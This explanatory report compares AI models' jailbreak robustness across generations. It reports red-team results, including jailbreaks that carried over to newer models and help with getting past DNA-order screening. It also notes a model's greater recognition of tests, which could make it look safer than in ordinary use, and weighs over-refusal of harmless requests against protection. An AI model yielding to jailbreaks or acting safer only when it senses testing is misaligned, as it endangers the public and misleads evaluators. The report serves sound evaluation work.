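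Anthropic also reran older models on its test of plainly harmful requests, which uses no jailbreaks and leaves out the production classifiers. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response 94.67% of the time, compared with 96.94% for Fable 5, so it failed about 1.7 times as often. With the Claude.ai system prompt, both models gave harmless responses about 99.5% of the time, and Fable 5.1 refused fewer harmless requests (0.34%, down from 0.59%). A developer could accurately call the new model worse, unchanged or better, depending on which figure it chose.

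Developers can change a model's safeguards without changing its name. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a classifier introduced in August cut biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. Biology results from June therefore describe a much stricter system than the one people were using in September.

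Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. As the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, they again share one model and differ only in their safeguards. Only tests of Fable 5.2 can therefore show how hard its stricter safeguards are to get past.

### GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits the improvement to new training techniques and says that it extends to longer exchanges.

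According to OpenAI, Astra also handled unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and made fewer needless refusals. This suggests that Astra wasn't just refusing more of everything. But the finding comes from a different set of prompts, so it doesn't show how many harmless cybersecurity requests Astra refuses.

The next release partly reversed this progress. Mowshowitz (2026), summarizing OpenAI's findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that both models became less resistant to jailbreaks and that OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. If that adjustment made the models more cautious, a test of the released versions could show little change even though the underlying models had become easier to manipulate.

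Outside testers found a clearer example in biology. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test of whether a model will help someone get past the safety checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. With the biology classifiers switched off, earlier pre-release OpenAI models had refused every request, but an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1% of requests. SecureBio reported preliminary findings on 30 October, and OpenAI supplied updated versions a week later. With the classifiers off, the new version refused every request.

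In every version with production safeguards, classifiers blocked all of these requests throughout the assessment, so a comparison of complete systems would have shown no change from one generation to the next. The weakness would still have mattered if someone got past the classifiers, and SecureBio points out that developers may also switch the classifiers off for trusted users. The evidence that the weakness was fixed is weaker than the evidence that it existed, because a model that now refuses every request on one test may still accept similar requests elsewhere.

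The UK institute's newest published comparison, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026), measures capability rather than robustness. AISI tested those two models and GPT-5.6 Sol on a simulated company network with their cyber safeguards disabled. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs. Because a jailbreak of a more capable model can do more damage, a new model that is exactly as hard to jailbreak as its predecessor may still increase the overall risk.

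The evidence does not yet show whether Google's safeguards improved between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 Neon. FAR.AI tested the first model and Gray Swan tested the second, but their results aren't comparable because they used different attacks and counted success differently.

### Newer models that were no safer

In a controlled comparison of Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI used the same kinds of attack and the same threshold for both models. Ten expert-guided attacks were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. But Grok 4.5 had a similar or larger number of universal jailbreaks in each of the other four domains, and more overall under random search.

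A fall from ten to zero among 500 attacks is unlikely to be chance, so the improvement in biology is probably real. Grok's developer may have added a defence specifically for biology. A test confined to that subject would have shown progress and missed that Grok 4.5 was no harder to misuse for explosives or hacking.

Fixed attacks may be too weak to reveal a real difference between two well-defended models. In the same experiment, Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but they also found none for the earlier Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Anthropic's automated attacker, however, which adapts to the model's answers, showed a tenfold difference between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

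A public jailbreak for DeepSeek-V3.2 also worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which the developer could easily have checked. It took about 15 minutes of work and succeeded on every harmful request that Struppek and colleagues tried. Two other attacks, which took about 45 and 150 minutes, each succeeded 99.6% of the time.

V4-Pro refused every time Struppek and colleagues asked directly for the same kinds of help, so it would have scored perfectly in a comparison based only on plain requests. The jailbreaks also left its abilities in biology, chemistry and coding almost intact. These results show that V4-Pro still has a known weakness after the upgrade from V3.2, but they don't show that it is weaker than V3.2.

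### Why old attacks favour new models

One way to compare generations is to save the jailbreaks that worked on one model and try them on the next. 0DIN did this with its catalogue and found that 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. It concluded that Anthropic's security was improving measurably with each generation.

The last figure is too low because Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 before 0DIN finished testing. But even a complete count could exaggerate the improvement, because researchers must have found the older entries in the catalogue by attacking older models.

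Suppose a publisher has two chatbots that are equally bad at keeping the murderer's name secret. Out of 1,000 possible wordings of a request, 100 get the name from the old chatbot and 100 get it from the new one, with no connection between the two sets. If the publisher tries the 100 wordings that work on the old chatbot on the new one, only about ten will succeed, so the new chatbot will look ten times as robust. If the publisher had started with the wordings that work on the new chatbot, the old one would have looked ten times as robust.

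Real models share many weaknesses, so the bias is usually smaller than this. It is probably largest when a developer has trained the new model on the saved attacks. OpenAI's figures of 59% and 91.5% may be biased in the same way if its set consists mainly of jailbreaks that people found on earlier models. An evaluator can reduce the bias by collecting attacks against both models and trying every attack on each. Replaying old jailbreaks is still a good way to check whether known weaknesses have been fixed, and would have exposed DeepSeek-V4-Pro's problem before release.

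### How a wider safety margin can look like progress

A developer can also make a system harder to jailbreak by letting it block more harmless requests. For example, the publisher's classifier might give every message a suspicion score and block those above a cut-off. Suppose harmless questions about the novels score 0 on average, and disguised attempts to learn the murderer's name score 2 on average. If both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, no cut-off separates them completely.

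The publisher can lower the cut-off, which widens the safety margin, or retrain the classifier so that disguised attempts score 3 on average. The table compares these options for a tester who makes one independent attempt every two minutes. The chatbot always gives the name if the classifier lets the message through.

| Classifier | Cut-off | Harmless questions blocked | Disguised attempts that succeed | Average time to first success |
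|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 2.3% | 50% | 4 minutes |
| Original | 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 13 minutes |
| Original | 0 | 50% | 2.3% | 88 minutes |
| Retrained | 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 13 minutes |
| Retrained | 1 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 88 minutes |

Lowering the original classifier's cut-off from 2 to 0 makes the chatbot take 22 times as long to jailbreak, but it also blocks half of all harmless questions, and neither the model nor the classifier gets any better at recognising an attack. Retraining the classifier and setting its cut-off at 1 gives the same protection while blocking about a third as many harmless questions. Testers who record only the time to the first successful jailbreak can't distinguish between the two changes.

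A wider margin does give extra protection, but customers dislike it, and the developer may have to narrow it, as Anthropic did when it removed most of its biology blocks on Fable 5. A developer that reports the higher robustness at launch should therefore test again after narrowing the margin.

For Fable 5.1, the effect of a more accurate classifier is hard to separate from that of a wider safety margin. Anthropic chose a wider margin because the model was better at hacking, but expected fewer harmless requests to be blocked by mistake than at Fable 5's launch. Since the automated attacker did about equally well against both models, the classifier may have become more accurate. But some of the reduction in blocks came from allowing work that Anthropic had previously restricted. The UK institute's comparison of ten minutes with seven hours doesn't include the rate of blocked harmless requests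 for either model, so a wider margin could explain some of that gap too.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

To find out whether a developer's safeguards have improved, an evaluator has to keep the following conditions the same for both models.

| Condition | What can go wrong if it changes |
|---|---|
| Testers | A more skilled team makes its model look weaker |
| Budget | A model tested for 74 hours may seem as safe as one tested for 1,000 |
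| Attacks | Jailbreaks collected from the old model make the new one look stronger |
| Harms | A gain in biology can hide a lack of progress on explosives |
| Threshold | Fewer findings count when "critical severity" replaces "universal" |
| Access | Testers who can send prompts by script, or switch off a classifier, may get further |
| Harmless requests blocked | A wider safety margin looks like better detection |

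Using the same testers for both models can skew the comparison, because they will bring what they learned from breaking the first model to the second. An evaluator could recruit several teams of similar skill, have half start with the old model and half with the new one, and then swap. The first round would compare the models without this learning, and the second would show how much it helps.

Testers should also replay a shared set of attacks on both models to check whether old weaknesses remain. They should then spend equal time developing new attacks on each model, because reused attacks don't show how well a model resists an attacker who adapts.

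The evaluator could adjust both models' classifiers until they block the same share of a common set of harmless requests, and then compare the attacks that get through. If a developer won't allow that, it can at least publish the share of harmless requests blocked and the share of attacks that get through for each model. The harmless requests should come from the same field as the harmful ones, since a classifier that blocks half of all biology questions may block very few requests in a test made up mostly of recipes and emails.

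This comparison requires a working copy of the old model with its original safeguards. Anthropic and FAR.AI have both retested older models, so retesting is feasible, at least with automated tests. A human campaign would cost more because testers would spend part of their time attacking a model that may already be obsolete.

According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, which could distort a comparison between them. If a newer model is more likely to refuse when it recognises a test, it will look safer than it is in ordinary use. Evaluators can partly check for this by making test requests resemble real traffic as closely as possible.

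A controlled comparison also leaves out some of what matters to the public, because attackers use the newest tools and can choose the least protected model that can do the job. Timm and colleagues warn that someone refused by one model could "shop around" for another. A government that wants to know whether misuse is becoming harder should therefore also track, each year, how much effort it takes to jailbreak the least protected model with a given dangerous ability.
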